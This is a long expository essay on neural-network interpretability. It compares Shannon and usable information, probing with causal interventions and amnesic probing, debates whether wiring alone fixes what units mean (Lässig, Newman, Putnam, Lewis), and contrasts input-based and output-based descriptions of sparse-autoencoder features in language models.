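With no input, a reader's best prediction is a probability of 1/2 for "yes", which gives a loss of 1 bit. Access to a, b and c doesn't reduce a linear reader's loss. Raising the weight on a raises the predicted probability of "yes" whenever a is 1, but the answer is "no" in half of those cases. The same is true of b and c. Average loss is a convex function of the weights, so if no small change from zero reduces it, no large change does either. The usable information is therefore 1 − 1 = 0 bits. Layer 2 holds d and c, and a linear reader can bring its loss arbitrarily close to zero by putting a large weight on d, so the usable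 information there is 1 bit. The Shannon information is 1 bit in both cases.

That calculation leaves out q, the extra unit in layer 1. Since d equals a + b − 2q, a linear reader that also takes q as input gets the full bit one layer earlier. The last column below adds up the information linear readers get about a, b and c separately.

| What the reader sees | Shannon bits about the answer | Usable bits about the answer | Usable bits about a, b and c |
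|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| a, b, c, q | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| d, c (layer 2) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| d (output) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Usable information is also easier to measure than Shannon information. Xu and colleagues prove that when the set of readers is simple enough, estimates from a sample come close to the true value, even for data with many dimensions.

### What a changing profile can show

Deeper in the network, the original bits become harder to read and the answer becomes easier to read. We would expect this pattern from Clancy's signifier divide, but the Shannon totals can't show it.

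The rise doesn't show that the layers represent the output rather than the input. "a and b differ" is a fact about the input, but it is the same event as the answer, so a linear reader gets exactly the same number of bits about each at every stage. Deeper layers can also make other facts about the input more usable. A linear reader might get little information from the pixels about whether a picture contains a dog but a lot from a classifier's last hidden layer, which only shows that the network has made a complicated fact easier to read.

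Usable information also differs from mutual information because it depends on which variable is being predicted. A linear reader gets 0 bits about d from a and b. If it has to give probabilities for the four combinations of a and b, it gets 1 bit from d, which reduces the four possibilities to two. This asymmetry shows which is easier to predict from the other, not which stands for the other. Xu and colleagues say that effects are usually easier to predict from causes than causes from effects. Here a and b cause d, but the linear reader can predict them more easily from d than it can predict d from them.

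The profile also depends on the reader. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls usable information an observer-relative generalisation of Shannon's measure. A reader that compares its weighted sum with a threshold, and gives one probability of "yes" above it and another below, can separate the case a = b = 0 from the other three. It gets 0.31 bits about the answer from a, b and c, where the smoother linear reader gets none. A reader with a small hidden layer can compute q itself and get the full bit at every stage.

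Linear readers suit transformers because each part of the network begins by taking weighted sums of the residual stream, so what a linear reader finds is in a form that the next part can use directly. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) proposes that the constraints of the architecture explain why such simple readers do so well on language models. But the architecture also explains part of the profile across layers. The unembedding is itself linear, so a linear reader can always recover the model's prediction from the final vector, even in an untrained model.

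The profile is flat again if we use the rest of the network as the reader, which might seem more natural because it actually receives the layer's activity. In the three-bit network, the rest of the network gets the whole bit about the answer from either layer 1 or layer 2. In any network without random steps, it likewise gets the same amount from every layer. The profile rises only if we give every layer the same reader, one that is weaker than the rest of the network at the early layers.

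Probes for a model's future output raise a related problem. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) examines separately whether hidden states reveal later events in a story and whether changing those states changes the events, because information about the future might reflect anticipation or might just be useful for predicting the current word. A probe may also succeed by using information about the story so far to predict what usually follows, in which case the vector needn't contain anything that stands for the later event.

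### Information that the network uses

A probe is separate from the model, so it may find information that the model's later layers ignore. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the field's open problems, since probes detect correlations rather than causal variables.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, test whether a model uses a property by removing information about it from the model's internal vectors. They train a linear probe for the property, delete the directions the probe relies on, train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no linear probe does appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. They then run the rest of the model on the altered vectors. As a control, they delete the same number of random directions.

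They applied this to BERT's last layer. With the vectors intact, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly. This figure is high because the word to be predicted was visible in the input.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Word accuracy after removal (%) | Word accuracy after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
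| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Elazar and colleagues found that a probe could identify the start of a phrase more accurately than a word's grammatical relation. Removing information about phrase boundaries did not hurt the network's performance, but removing information about parts of speech hurt it a lot. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy had no clear correlation with the effect of removal. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because removing them required deleting 738 directions, and deleting random directions did nearly as much damage.

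In a second set of experiments, they hid the word that BERT had to predict, as in its training. The tag then belongs to a word that isn't in the input, so a probe for it tests for a property of the correct output. Removing the directions that encode coarse parts of speech cut word accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%, while removing random directions cut it only to 54.6%. Accuracy fell far more for conjunctions than for nouns, and BERT sometimes predicted "rotate" instead of "and", or "say" instead of "of". The deleted directions evidently help to determine what kind of word BERT produces. We could describe them as standing for "the output will be a conjunction" or for "this context calls for a conjunction", which is a fact about the input. Showing that a model uses a representation doesn't settle which of these it stands for.

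The experiments also show that a probe's accuracy across layers can point to the wrong layer. With the word hidden, removing information about coarse parts of speech did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, but probes could read that information accurately only towards the last layers. If we placed the border where a property becomes readable, we would miss the early layers where removing it matters.

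The method removes only information that a linear probe can detect. Elazar and colleagues found that later layers recovered some of the deleted information, and warn that removing one property may damage others that correlate with it. A finding that a property is unused also applies only to the layer it was removed from. Removing phrase-boundary information from the last layer had no effect, but removing it from some middle layers reduced accuracy when the word was hidden.

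### Fifteen features for names

Features with convincing labels raise the same problem. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) studied GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a book to", where the right answer is the name that appears only once. Munigety trained a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that splits a layer's activity into many features, few of which are active at once. The autoencoder received GPT-2's activity after the last word of the prompt. For each of sixteen names, at least one feature was strongly active when that name was the right answer and only weakly active when it was the repeated name.

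Munigety measured how much of the activity vector the fifteen most selective features could reconstruct. Those features explained 30.7% of its variance, while the full set explained 99.7%. So even if the labels for the fifteen features are right, they describe less than a third of the variance in this vector.

Variance doesn't measure use either. When Munigety deleted all fifteen features at once, the model still chose the right name in 98.4% of cases, down from 100%. Deleting a single feature weakened the model's preference for that feature's name but had almost no effect on other prompts. Munigety concludes that the features contribute to the answer but aren't necessary for it, because the model has other ways to reach it.

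Among ten features from one autoencoder, the more selective ones tended to have less effect when deleted (correlation −0.56). Ten features are too few to establish a general rule, but enough to show that choosing the most selective feature can be a mistake. When Munigety reworded the prompts, the features stayed active, but the average effect of deleting one fell from 0.89 to 0.42 (in units of the model's output scores).

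The labels are ambiguous in the same way as unit d. A "Mary" feature could stand for "Mary is the name that appears once" or for "the next word will be Mary". The model answered every test prompt correctly before the deletions, so on those prompts one description was true whenever the other was.

### Testing presence and use together

Several recent experiments combine probes with interventions, and the two methods often give different results. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activity at the positions that contain the objects changed the model's answer, although probes recovered little about the count. In the last layer, a probe could read the count from those positions, but replacing the activity there no longer changed the answer. A probe's success or failure therefore doesn't show whether the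 model uses a representation.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer models to close nested brackets in the right order. Probes could read how deeply nested each position was, but deleting the directions the probes relied on had almost no effect. Blocking the connection through which a closing bracket attends to its matching opening bracket, however, reduced accuracy by about 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a random connection. But other interventions indicated that the deleted directions help compute where the model attends. A representation can therefore contribute to a computation and still seem unimportant in one removal test.

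Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe designed to detect truth. They gave the language model Gemma-2-9B factual statements and told it to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly. They then ranked 16,384 features twice, once by how closely they matched the probe's weights and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features. Deleting features that appeared on both lists changed between 13% and 27% of answers, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and deleting random features changed 1%. The gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5% when the researchers chose features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half.

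The direction of the changes gives some evidence about what the shared features stand for. In a test on 800 statements, with the model instructed to answer wrongly, deleting sixteen of these features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. If the features recorded that a statement is true, they should push a model following this instruction towards "False", and deleting them should produce more "True" answers. The opposite happened, which fits features that push the model towards the answer "True" better than features that record whether the statement is true. This evidence is weak because the model answered 40% of the statements correctly despite the instruction, but the input and output readings at least predict different results here.

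## Whether a network's wiring alone fixes what its units mean

Researchers supplied the labels used to train these probes, so a probe's success can't show that the activity would have had the same meaning without those labels. Similarly, a program can decode the same string of bits in a computer file as a picture, sound or text. Nothing in the string seems to make one decoding right, so its meaning appears to come from an outside decoder. The meaning of a network's units may also have to come from outside once we remove every label from its inputs and outputs.

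Suppose somebody receives the weights of the three-bit network without any labels. They can work out that one input, c, has no effect on the output, and that the output is 1 when the other two inputs, a and b, differ. But a and b have identical weights, so they can't tell from the wiring which one the user called the first bit. They also can't tell what the bits stand for, because the same network could control a staircase lamp that is on when the switches on two floors are in different positions, with c as a switch that isn't connected to the lamp.

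### Ambiguity as conditional entropy

In *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, Lässig (2025) argues that the pattern of connections in a network can fix meanings in a way that a bit string can't. Lässig defines the ambiguity of a representation R as H(I|R), the uncertainty about its interpretation I that remains once R is known. The work is motivated by theories of consciousness in which the state of a brain alone determines what its owner experiences. If so, that state can't be open to several interpretations.

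The byte 01000001 can represent the number 65 in binary or the letter A in the usual code for text. Suppose it could also represent a shade of grey or the loudness of a sound, and all four interpretations are equally likely. Its ambiguity, measured as entropy, is then log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the surrounding bytes raise the probability of the letter to 97% and leave 1% for each of the others, the ambiguity falls to about 0.24 bits. Entropy depends on the set of possible interpretations, which somebody has to specify. Adding a fifth equally likely interpretation would raise the original 2 bits to about 2.32 without changing the byte.

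### Identifying shuffled units

Lässig's networks classify images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. Each has 784 input units, one for each pixel of a 28 × 28 image, then two hidden layers of 50 units and ten output units. Lässig made 1,000 networks of each of three kinds: untrained, trained in the standard way, and trained with dropout. Dropout switches off a random 20% of the hidden units at each step of training, so that the network can't rely on any single one. The two trained kinds classified digits almost equally well.

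Lässig then shuffled each network's ten output units and tried to work out which digit each one stood for, using only their incoming weights. Lässig first calculated the cosine similarity between the weights of each of the 45 pairs of units. This is 1 when two units weight the last hidden layer in the same proportions, and close to 0 when their weights are unrelated.

One method, geometric matching, compares these similarities with a reference. Lässig made the reference by averaging the similarities in five networks where each output unit's digit was known. For each of ten test networks, Lässig tried all 3,628,800 possible orders of the output units and chose the one that best matched the reference. The other method uses a learned decoder, a small transformer that Lässig trained on the similarities from 800 labelled networks and tested on 200 others.

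| Networks | Geometric matching (%) | Learned decoder (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 12 | 10 |
| Standard training | 38 | 25 |
| Dropout | 100 | 75 |

Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. In a dropout network, the correct order was clearly closer to the reference than any other, while in a standard network many wrong orders were nearly as close. Lässig suggests that dropout forces the units for similar digits to rely on the same features, so those units end up with similar weights and each digit gets a distinctive position among the others.

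Several controls support the claim that the digits' positions in the whole pattern matter. The learned decoder did much worse when it had only the target unit's similarities to the other nine units, without the similarities among those nine. Lässig also applied geometric matching to smaller groups of output units from the dropout networks. With two units it was right half the time, exactly chance, because the first unit is as similar to the second as the second is to the first. Bits a and b of the three-bit network have the same symmetry. As the groups grew, accuracy rose steadily relative to chance, reaching ten times chance with all ten units. The matching also worked well between networks with different hidden layers.

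Lässig next tried to locate the input units, again after shuffling them. A learned decoder used the similarities between their outgoing weights to predict each pixel's distance from the centre of the image. Its R², the share of the variation in distance that the predictions account for, was 0.844 for standard networks, 0.695 for dropout networks and about zero for untrained ones. Lässig describes this as decoding spatial position, but at least four pixels share each distance, and usually eight or more do, so even a perfect prediction would leave at least 2 bits of uncertainty about which pixel it was. Pixels near the edge are also blank in almost every image, so training affects their weights differently from those of central pixels. The decoder may have relied on that difference, without recovering which pixels are neighbours.

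### From accuracy to ambiguity

A decoder's accuracy gives only an upper limit on ambiguity, because a better decoder might find more. Lässig uses Fano's inequality to calculate the limit. With ten equally likely digits and accuracy A,

H ≤ h(1 − A) + (1 − A) log₂ 9

where h(p) is the entropy of an event that happens with probability p. Before decoding, the uncertainty is log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. An accuracy of 100% brings it to zero, and 38% guarantees only that it is no more than 2.92 bits. The learned decoder's 75% on dropout networks gives a limit of 1.60 bits, although geometric matching reduces the limit for the same kind of network to zero. So part of what these figures measure is the quality of the decoder, as it was for probes.

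This weakens Lässig's conclusion that ambiguity is largely independent of performance. Lässig bases that conclusion on the finding that standard and dropout networks perform equally well, although units are easier to identify in dropout networks. But the low score for standard networks may show only that geometric matching is a poor way to read them. If the score did measure how definite a unit's meaning is, the "7" unit would have a less definite meaning in a standard network than in a dropout network, even though it does the same job equally well in both.

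The score for the input units is even harder to interpret. If the decoder's errors follow a normal distribution, an R² of 0.844 corresponds to about 1.34 bits of information about distance. Lässig divides this by the entropy of the distance and reports that uncertainty falls by at least 65%. But distance is continuous, so its entropy depends on the unit of length. Lässig uses units in which the distance has a standard deviation of 1. In pixels, the same 1.34 bits are about 33% of the entropy.

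### Where the names come from

Lässig acknowledges that the experiments measure H(I|R,C), the ambiguity for someone who also knows the context C (the dataset, the architecture and what kind of thing the units stand for), but regards this as a practical limitation. A decoder could tell from the output weights whether a network had learned digits or items of clothing, with 99.8% accuracy for dropout networks and 84.3% for standard ones. A universal decoder, trained on many kinds of network, might therefore infer the context from the wiring too. But the decoder in that test chose between only two datasets, and it had learned to tell them apart by training on labelled networks. A universal decoder would choose among more candidates, but it would still need labelled examples to learn what each one is.

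Lässig also considers the objection that these decoders are themselves outside decoders, and replies that they discover structure already in the networks, whereas a file format such as JPEG imposes a convention. The results partly support this reply. Training leaves a pattern in the weights that recurs in networks with different random starting weights and is absent from untrained networks. But the decoder doesn't find the names of the digits in that pattern. If Lässig had labelled every "4" unit in the five reference networks "cherry", the matching would have found the cherry unit in each dropout network with the same perfect accuracy.

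If a decoder trained on labelled examples only has to identify new ones, the bit strings of many ordinary files also pass the test, although Lässig puts bit strings at the ambiguous end of the scale. JPEG files, for example, all begin with the same two bytes, so a classifier trained on 800 labelled files could easily separate pictures from music.

The experiments give some evidence on whether the wiring reflects inputs or outputs. Suppose an engineer trains a network to answer "4" to pictures of 7s and "7" to pictures of 4s. This amounts to ordinary training with two output units exchanged, so geometric matching would identify the unit that responds to pictures of 7s as "7", although the network uses it to answer "4". The similarities between output units depend on resemblances among the images rather than on what people call the answers or do with them. There is no comparable result for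 hidden units. Lässig tested only input and output units, where the engineer's assignments provide a correct answer to check against.

### Newman's objection

The philosophical difficulty of getting meaning from structure is much older than neural networks. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell claimed that we can know only the structure of the unperceived parts of the world. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, replied that this would leave us knowing almost nothing about them.

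Two systems have the same structure if we can pair their members one to one so that a relation holds between members of the first exactly when a corresponding relation holds between their partners in the second. Newman's example is a group of four people who each know exactly two of the others. Four dots on a circle, with lines joining neighbours, have the same structure. We can give this structure to any four things, such as planets, by pairing each planet with a person and defining two planets as "linked" when their partners know each other. So when we say that some relation gives the planets this structure, we are saying only that there are four of them. Kleiner, in *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science*, presents as a theorem the general result that any collection with the right number of members can have any given structure.

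We can do the same with Lässig's output units. If we pair them with ten towns and treat any two towns as being as similar as their units, the towns match the wiring perfectly. This works even though each digit has a unique position in the pattern. Kleiner discusses automorphisms, which are ways of rearranging a structure's members that preserve all its relations. Exchanging a and b in the three-bit network is one. The ten output units of a dropout network seem to have none, apart from leaving every unit where it is, so once we know that they stand for digits, there is only one good way to assign the digits. But Newman's objection concerns the earlier step of choosing digits rather than towns.

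One could object that the relation between the towns is artificial. Newman considered a similar defence, which separates real relations from "fictitious" ones, whose only property is that they hold between certain things. He replied that once we name the things, we can usually find a relation that is trivial but not fictitious, such as "denoted by letters of different alphabets". The defender would then have to require an important relation, but we can't judge importance if we know only which things the relations connect. Newman concluded that we must know at least one relation directly, such as closeness in a chain of causes.

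Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two readings of the objection. On the first, we can learn from structure only how many things there are, while on the second we can learn how things are related but not which things they are. Lässig's results fit the second reading better. The similarities between output units are definite facts about each network, and we can use them to compare networks, but we have to get the names of the digits from another source.

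### Putnam's permutations

Hilary Putnam later made a similar argument about language. In its simplest version, as summarised in PhilPapers' *the model theoretic argument*, we permute the objects in the world so that "cat" applies to other things, perhaps cherries. If we reinterpret all the other words to match, every true sentence stays true. Putnam didn't accept that the meanings of words are so indeterminate. He meant the argument to discredit metaphysical realism, the view that even an ideal theory could be false.

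The argument applies to Lässig's networks even if we keep the same digits. Suppose the "4" and "9" units have similar weights because 4s look like 9s. Now let the "4" unit stand for 1 and the "1" unit for 4. The "4" unit's similarity to the "9" unit no longer matches a resemblance between digits, since 1s don't look much like 9s. But we can replace resemblance with a new relation, "resembles, once we exchange 1 and 4", and every entry in the table fits again. The experiment rules this out only because the reference networks already link the similarities to ordinary resemblance between digits.

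### Restricting the candidates

Lewis, who also introduced the signalling game, gives the best reply in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984). He agrees that something besides making our theories true must constrain reference. Putnam had argued that any such constraint would be just more theory, which we could reinterpret like the rest. Lewis answers that a correct interpretation must conform to the constraint itself, not merely make a statement of it true. A critic can always ask what fixes the meaning of the words we use to state the constraint, but our failure to win that argument doesn't show that the constraint doesn't exist.

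Lewis prefers a constraint on what words can refer to. Some classes follow real similarities and differences in nature, while most are arbitrary collections. Other things being equal, an interpretation is better if it uses more natural classes. This constraint would count against the ten towns with their borrowed similarities and against "resembles, once we exchange 1 and 4". It is also the most promising way to defend Lässig, because few natural sets of ten things are likely to share all 45 similarities.

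The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) reports an objection by William Demopoulos that theories can make significant claims about relations that aren't natural. A network's unit might likewise learn an unnatural category, and a strong preference for natural ones would then give it the wrong label. Lewis treats naturalness as a matter of degree and lets other considerations outweigh it, so his view allows for unnatural categories, but we would need evidence besides the wiring to know when to accept one.

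The choice of relation inside the network also needs justification. Lässig compares weights but says that correlations in activity may matter more for consciousness. *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context* (2024) examines which of the brain's anatomical, causal and activation structures can affect behaviour in a way that preserves the structure. Similarity between output weights affects a network's behaviour, because units with nearly the same weights get nearly the same scores and the network is more likely to confuse their digits. This makes it a better candidate than a relation that an observer could calculate but that has no effect on the network's answers.

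Even with these restrictions, some natural alternative interpretations still fit the wiring. Suppose we mirror every training image. In Lässig's networks, every input unit connects to every unit in the first hidden layer, the starting weights are random, and training treats all the input units alike. Mirroring therefore changes only which input unit receives which pixel. Without labels on the input units, networks trained on mirrored digits are just as likely to end up with any given set of weights as networks trained on ordinary ones. Mirrored digits are as natural a set as ordinary digits, so Lewis's constraint gives us no reason to prefer either.

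A causal constraint could distinguish them, because it would depend on which images reach the network. But this adds a fact about the network's surroundings to the facts about its weights. Lewis says that in the usual causal theory, causal chains lead from external things into the speaker's head. For a network, chains in that direction would end at the input units, so the theory would favour input semantics from the start. An engineer could instead follow the chains that lead out of the network. If the output units controlled a machine that sorts letters by postcode, the "7" unit would then stand for the tray into which the machine drops the letter.

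## Language-model features described from both ends

Researchers can label a unit inside a language model by the text that activates it or by the words it makes more likely. They have done both for thousands of units. The two labels often differ, and how they differ seems to change from the first layers to the last.

### Keys and values

A transformer layer has two main parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward layer then processes each position separately. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2021), Mor Geva and colleagues proposed reading each hidden unit of a feed-forward layer as an entry in a memory. If x is the incoming vector, and we leave out the biases, the layer computes

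FF(x) = Σ_i f(x · k_i) v_i

The incoming weights of unit i are its key, k_i. The better x matches the key, the more active the unit becomes. The outgoing weights are its value, v_i, a vector that the active unit adds to the residual stream. The value raises the scores of some tokens and lowers those of others. So we can describe each unit both by the inputs that match its key and by the tokens its value promotes.

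Unit d in the three-bit network also has a key, the weights 1, 1 and −2 on a, b and q, and a value, which pushes the answer towards "yes". Its input and output descriptions pick out the same four inputs. In a language model the two descriptions can differ, since training could produce a unit that activates on company names and promotes city names.

The key-value reading allows both descriptions, but the value is harder to interpret than the key because later layers may change what the unit writes before the model produces a token. A common shortcut is to multiply the value by the unembedding and see which tokens score highest, but this ignores what those layers do.

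### Sparse autoencoders and steering

Because single units often have several meanings, most later work describes the features of sparse autoencoders instead. A sparse autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder:

a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

Here x is a layer's activity, a is a much longer list of feature activations, and x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of x. The function σ sets small activations to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x̂, usually with a penalty on active features so that only a few are active at once.

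Each feature has its own row of encoder weights, which determines when it is active, and its own decoder column, the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe the encoder as detective and the decoder as generative. This pair resembles the key and value of a unit in the language model, but it is trained differently. The language model's training adjusted its units' values to improve its predictions, whereas the autoencoder is trained only to reproduce x. Its training doesn't directly favor directions that affect the next token in a tidy way.

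To steer with a feature, Jørgensen and Hansen replace its activation a_i with a chosen number α, run the decoder, and add back the part of x that the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. Everything else cancels, and the new activity is

x′ = x + (α − a_i) w_i

where w_i is the feature's decoder column. Steering therefore pushes the layer's activity along the decoder direction, and uses the encoder only to find out how active the feature already was. So when researchers describe a feature by the texts that activate it and then test it by steering, they are examining two different sets of weights. If the results disagree, the model may really respond to one thing and promote another, or the autoencoder may have paired a detector with a direction that doesn't suit it.

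### Three ways to describe a feature

Researchers usually label a feature by collecting the texts that activate it most strongly and asking another language model what they have in common. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, call this method MaxAct and compare it with two methods that start from the output.

VocabProj is calculated from the language model's weights. It applies the model's final normalisation step to the feature's direction, multiplies the result by the unembedding, and gives the explaining model the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. TokenChange instead runs the language model on 32 random passages, with and without the feature set to a high value, and records which tokens' scores change most on average. The researchers estimate that describing all of one model's feed-forward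 features with MaxAct takes about 140 times as much computation as with VocabProj and nearly 400 times as much as with TokenChange.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then tested the descriptions against both the inputs and the outputs of the features. In the input test, a language model reads only the description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The description passes if the first five activate the feature more, on average, than the other five. In the output test, the researchers steer the feature while the model continues openings such as "I think", and do the same with two other features chosen at random. A judge model reads the description and picks which of the three sets of texts the description fits best, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

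They applied these tests to about 12,000 features in Google's Gemma-2 2B, OpenAI's GPT-2 small and two versions of Meta's Llama-3.1 8B. Most were sparse autoencoder features, but in the version of Llama trained to follow instructions, the features were individual neurons. The table gives the pass rates for one group of features on each test. MaxAct++ is a version of MaxAct that produces several descriptions and keeps the one that best predicts the feature's activity.

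| Method | Input test, Llama-3.1 Instruct neurons (%) | Output test, Gemma-2 residual-stream features (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MaxAct | 85.6 | 49.2 |
| MaxAct++ | 89.8 | not tested |
| VocabProj | 71.2 | 56.5 |
| TokenChange | 74.0 | 54.9 |

In every group, Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that MaxAct did better on the input test and the other two methods did better on the output test, with gaps of up to 15 to 30 points. Combining all three methods consistently beat using any one of them, except on the input test, where MaxAct++ stayed slightly ahead. For Gemma-2, the combinations scored 6 to 10 points higher than the best single method on both tests.

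The promoted tokens helped to predict what activates a feature, and the activating texts helped to predict what it promotes. We might not expect this if a feature had its meaning at one end only. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that part of the gain on the input test may come from length, because a longer description gives the sentence-writing model more chances to include a word that activates the feature. Even the best combinations passed the output test for only about 66% of residual-stream features and 45 to 50% of features in feed-forward layers, so many of these effects are still hard to put into words.

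One of their example features has to be described by both its inputs and its outputs. It activates mainly on text about business and finance, especially competition, and steering with it promotes the concept of war. An investigator would call it a business feature from the activating texts alone, or a war feature from the promoted tokens alone. Together, the texts and tokens suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", so the feature seems to promote "war" where the word is a metaphor.

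To see how common such cases are, the researchers compared the MaxAct and VocabProj descriptions of 100 Gemma-2 features by hand, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. In 41% of cases the two were similar. In 23% the promoted tokens expressed a more general concept than the activating texts. In another 23% the descriptions covered different aspects that made sense together, as with "war". In the remaining 13% the two had no clear connection. One of these features activated on mentions of notable places and organisations but promoted words about self-reflection and purpose.

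The output end can also reveal inputs that MaxAct misses. Some features are "dead": no text in a large collection activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 of these and built prompts from the tokens that VocabProj and TokenChange had found. The prompts activated 62% of the dead features in the residual stream, but only 9% of those in feed-forward layers. Nearly three quarters of the successes required only a start-of-text marker followed by a single token. The test was lenient, since a feature counted as a success if any of about 1,600 prompts activated it at all. But the result suggests that many residual-stream features respond to the same words they are associated with at the output.

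### Input scores and output scores

Gur-Arieh and colleagues graded descriptions of features, while Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, graded the features themselves, sorting them into input features, which mainly capture patterns in the input, and output features, which mainly influence the tokens the model generates.

Their two scores start from the same list. For each feature, they multiply the decoder direction by the unembedding, as in VocabProj, and keep the 20 highest-scoring tokens. Call this list ℓ. They also collect between 20 and 100 sentences that strongly activate the feature, and take from each sentence the token on which it is most active. Call this collection T. The input score is the fraction of T that also appears in ℓ:

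S_in = (number of tokens in T that are also in ℓ) / (number of tokens in T)

To calculate the output score, Arad and colleagues run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," with and without strong steering. Each time, they find the token in ℓ that the model ranks highest as the next token. If its rank is r, its probability is p and the vocabulary has |V| tokens, they calculate

P = (1 − r/|V|) p

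and the output score is the difference that steering makes:

S_out = P(steered) − P(unsteered)

Gemma-2 has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, so the factor in brackets is close to 1 for any token with a realistic chance of being chosen. At rank 1,000 it is still 0.996. The output score is therefore roughly the increase in the probability of the highest-ranked token on the list.

Two of their examples illustrate the scores. A feature in layer 8 has variants of "primary", with different capitalization and spacing, at the top of its list. It is most active on the word "primary", so its input score is 0.82, but its output score is only 0.000005. A feature in layer 22 has "hair" and its variants at the top of its list. Its input score is 0 and its output score is 0.81.

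When Arad and colleagues steered with the "hair" feature at a suitable strength, the model continued "She saw" with a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. At higher strength, it just repeated "hair". With the "primary" feature, weak steering had no visible effect, while strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary".

The "primary" feature does affect the output. The later layers use it as evidence that the text already contains "primary", and predict what usually comes next, such as "school". Its effect scores close to zero because "school" isn't the word the feature is associated with. By contrast, the later layers use the "hair" feature to predict "hair" itself. The two readings of a feature predict different words here, whereas both readings of d predicted the same answer in the three-bit network. This test is possible because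 a language model's input and output share a vocabulary, which also makes its features ambiguous.

The test shows how the rest of the model uses a feature. On a consumer theory such as Millikan's, this use determines the feature's content, so the "primary" feature would be close to a report and the "hair" feature close to a command. Someone who thinks content comes from correlation would still want to know what activates the "hair" feature, because an input score of 0 implies only that words such as "hair" don't activate it.

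### How the scores change with depth

Arad and colleagues calculated both scores for 100 random features in each layer of Gemma-2 2B, which has 26 layers, and Gemma-2 9B, which has 42. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, input scores fell to near zero and output scores rose. In the layers between, features tended to score low on both. Few features in any layer scored high on both.

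One of the exceptions is a feature in layer 18 of the smaller model, with an input score of 0.87 and an output score of 0.22. "Contact" is at the top of its list, but steering makes the model write "lenses", which appears further down the same list. Similarly, a feature for "have" produces "been", one for "long" produces "term", and one for "mission" produces "statement". These features seem to work like the "primary" feature. Each is associated with a word in the input and leads the model to write what follows that word. Its output score is higher only because the following word is also among its 20 tokens.

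To check this across many features, Arad and colleagues used pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance. They calculated it between the top token on each feature's list and the tokens that the steered model generated. For features with high input scores, these tended to be words that often go together. For features with a high output score and a low input score, the value was negative on average, probably because the model was generating the top token itself, and a word rarely comes directly after itself.

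### Steering results as a test

If features with high output scores control what the model writes, they should steer it better than other features do. Arad and colleagues first counted how many of a feature's 20 listed tokens appeared in each steered text. The average was between 0.5 and 0.6 for all features, and between 1.1 and 1.4 for those with output scores above 0.9. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. Depth alone didn't explain the improvement, since features from later layers averaged about 0.8 and the filter raised that too. But the comparison is close to circular, because the output score and the success measure both depend on whether steering makes the model produce tokens from the same list.

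The AxBench benchmark gives a more independent test. For each concept, a judge model rates whether the steered text includes the concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any rating is low. The table compares results for two layers of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2 9B. LoRA trains a small number of additional weights for each concept.

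| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder features, Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| The same, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over the original AxBench results. Much of that improvement appeared before they applied the filter, which they suggest may be due to different instructions or an unstable judge. The filter multiplied their own unfiltered score by about 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31. The filter also excludes concepts whose features score too low, so the filtered average covers fewer concepts than the averages for LoRA and prompting.

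Jørgensen and Hansen's work complicates the link between output scores and steering. Their pipeline labels features by matching their activity to the tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. Its steering comes close to LoRA on AxBench but remains below prompting. The full pipeline discards features with low output scores, but with only the parts that use activity, it still selected features that were "surprisingly causal of their identified labels". So with careful labelling, what activates a feature can be a fairly good guide to what it makes the model write.

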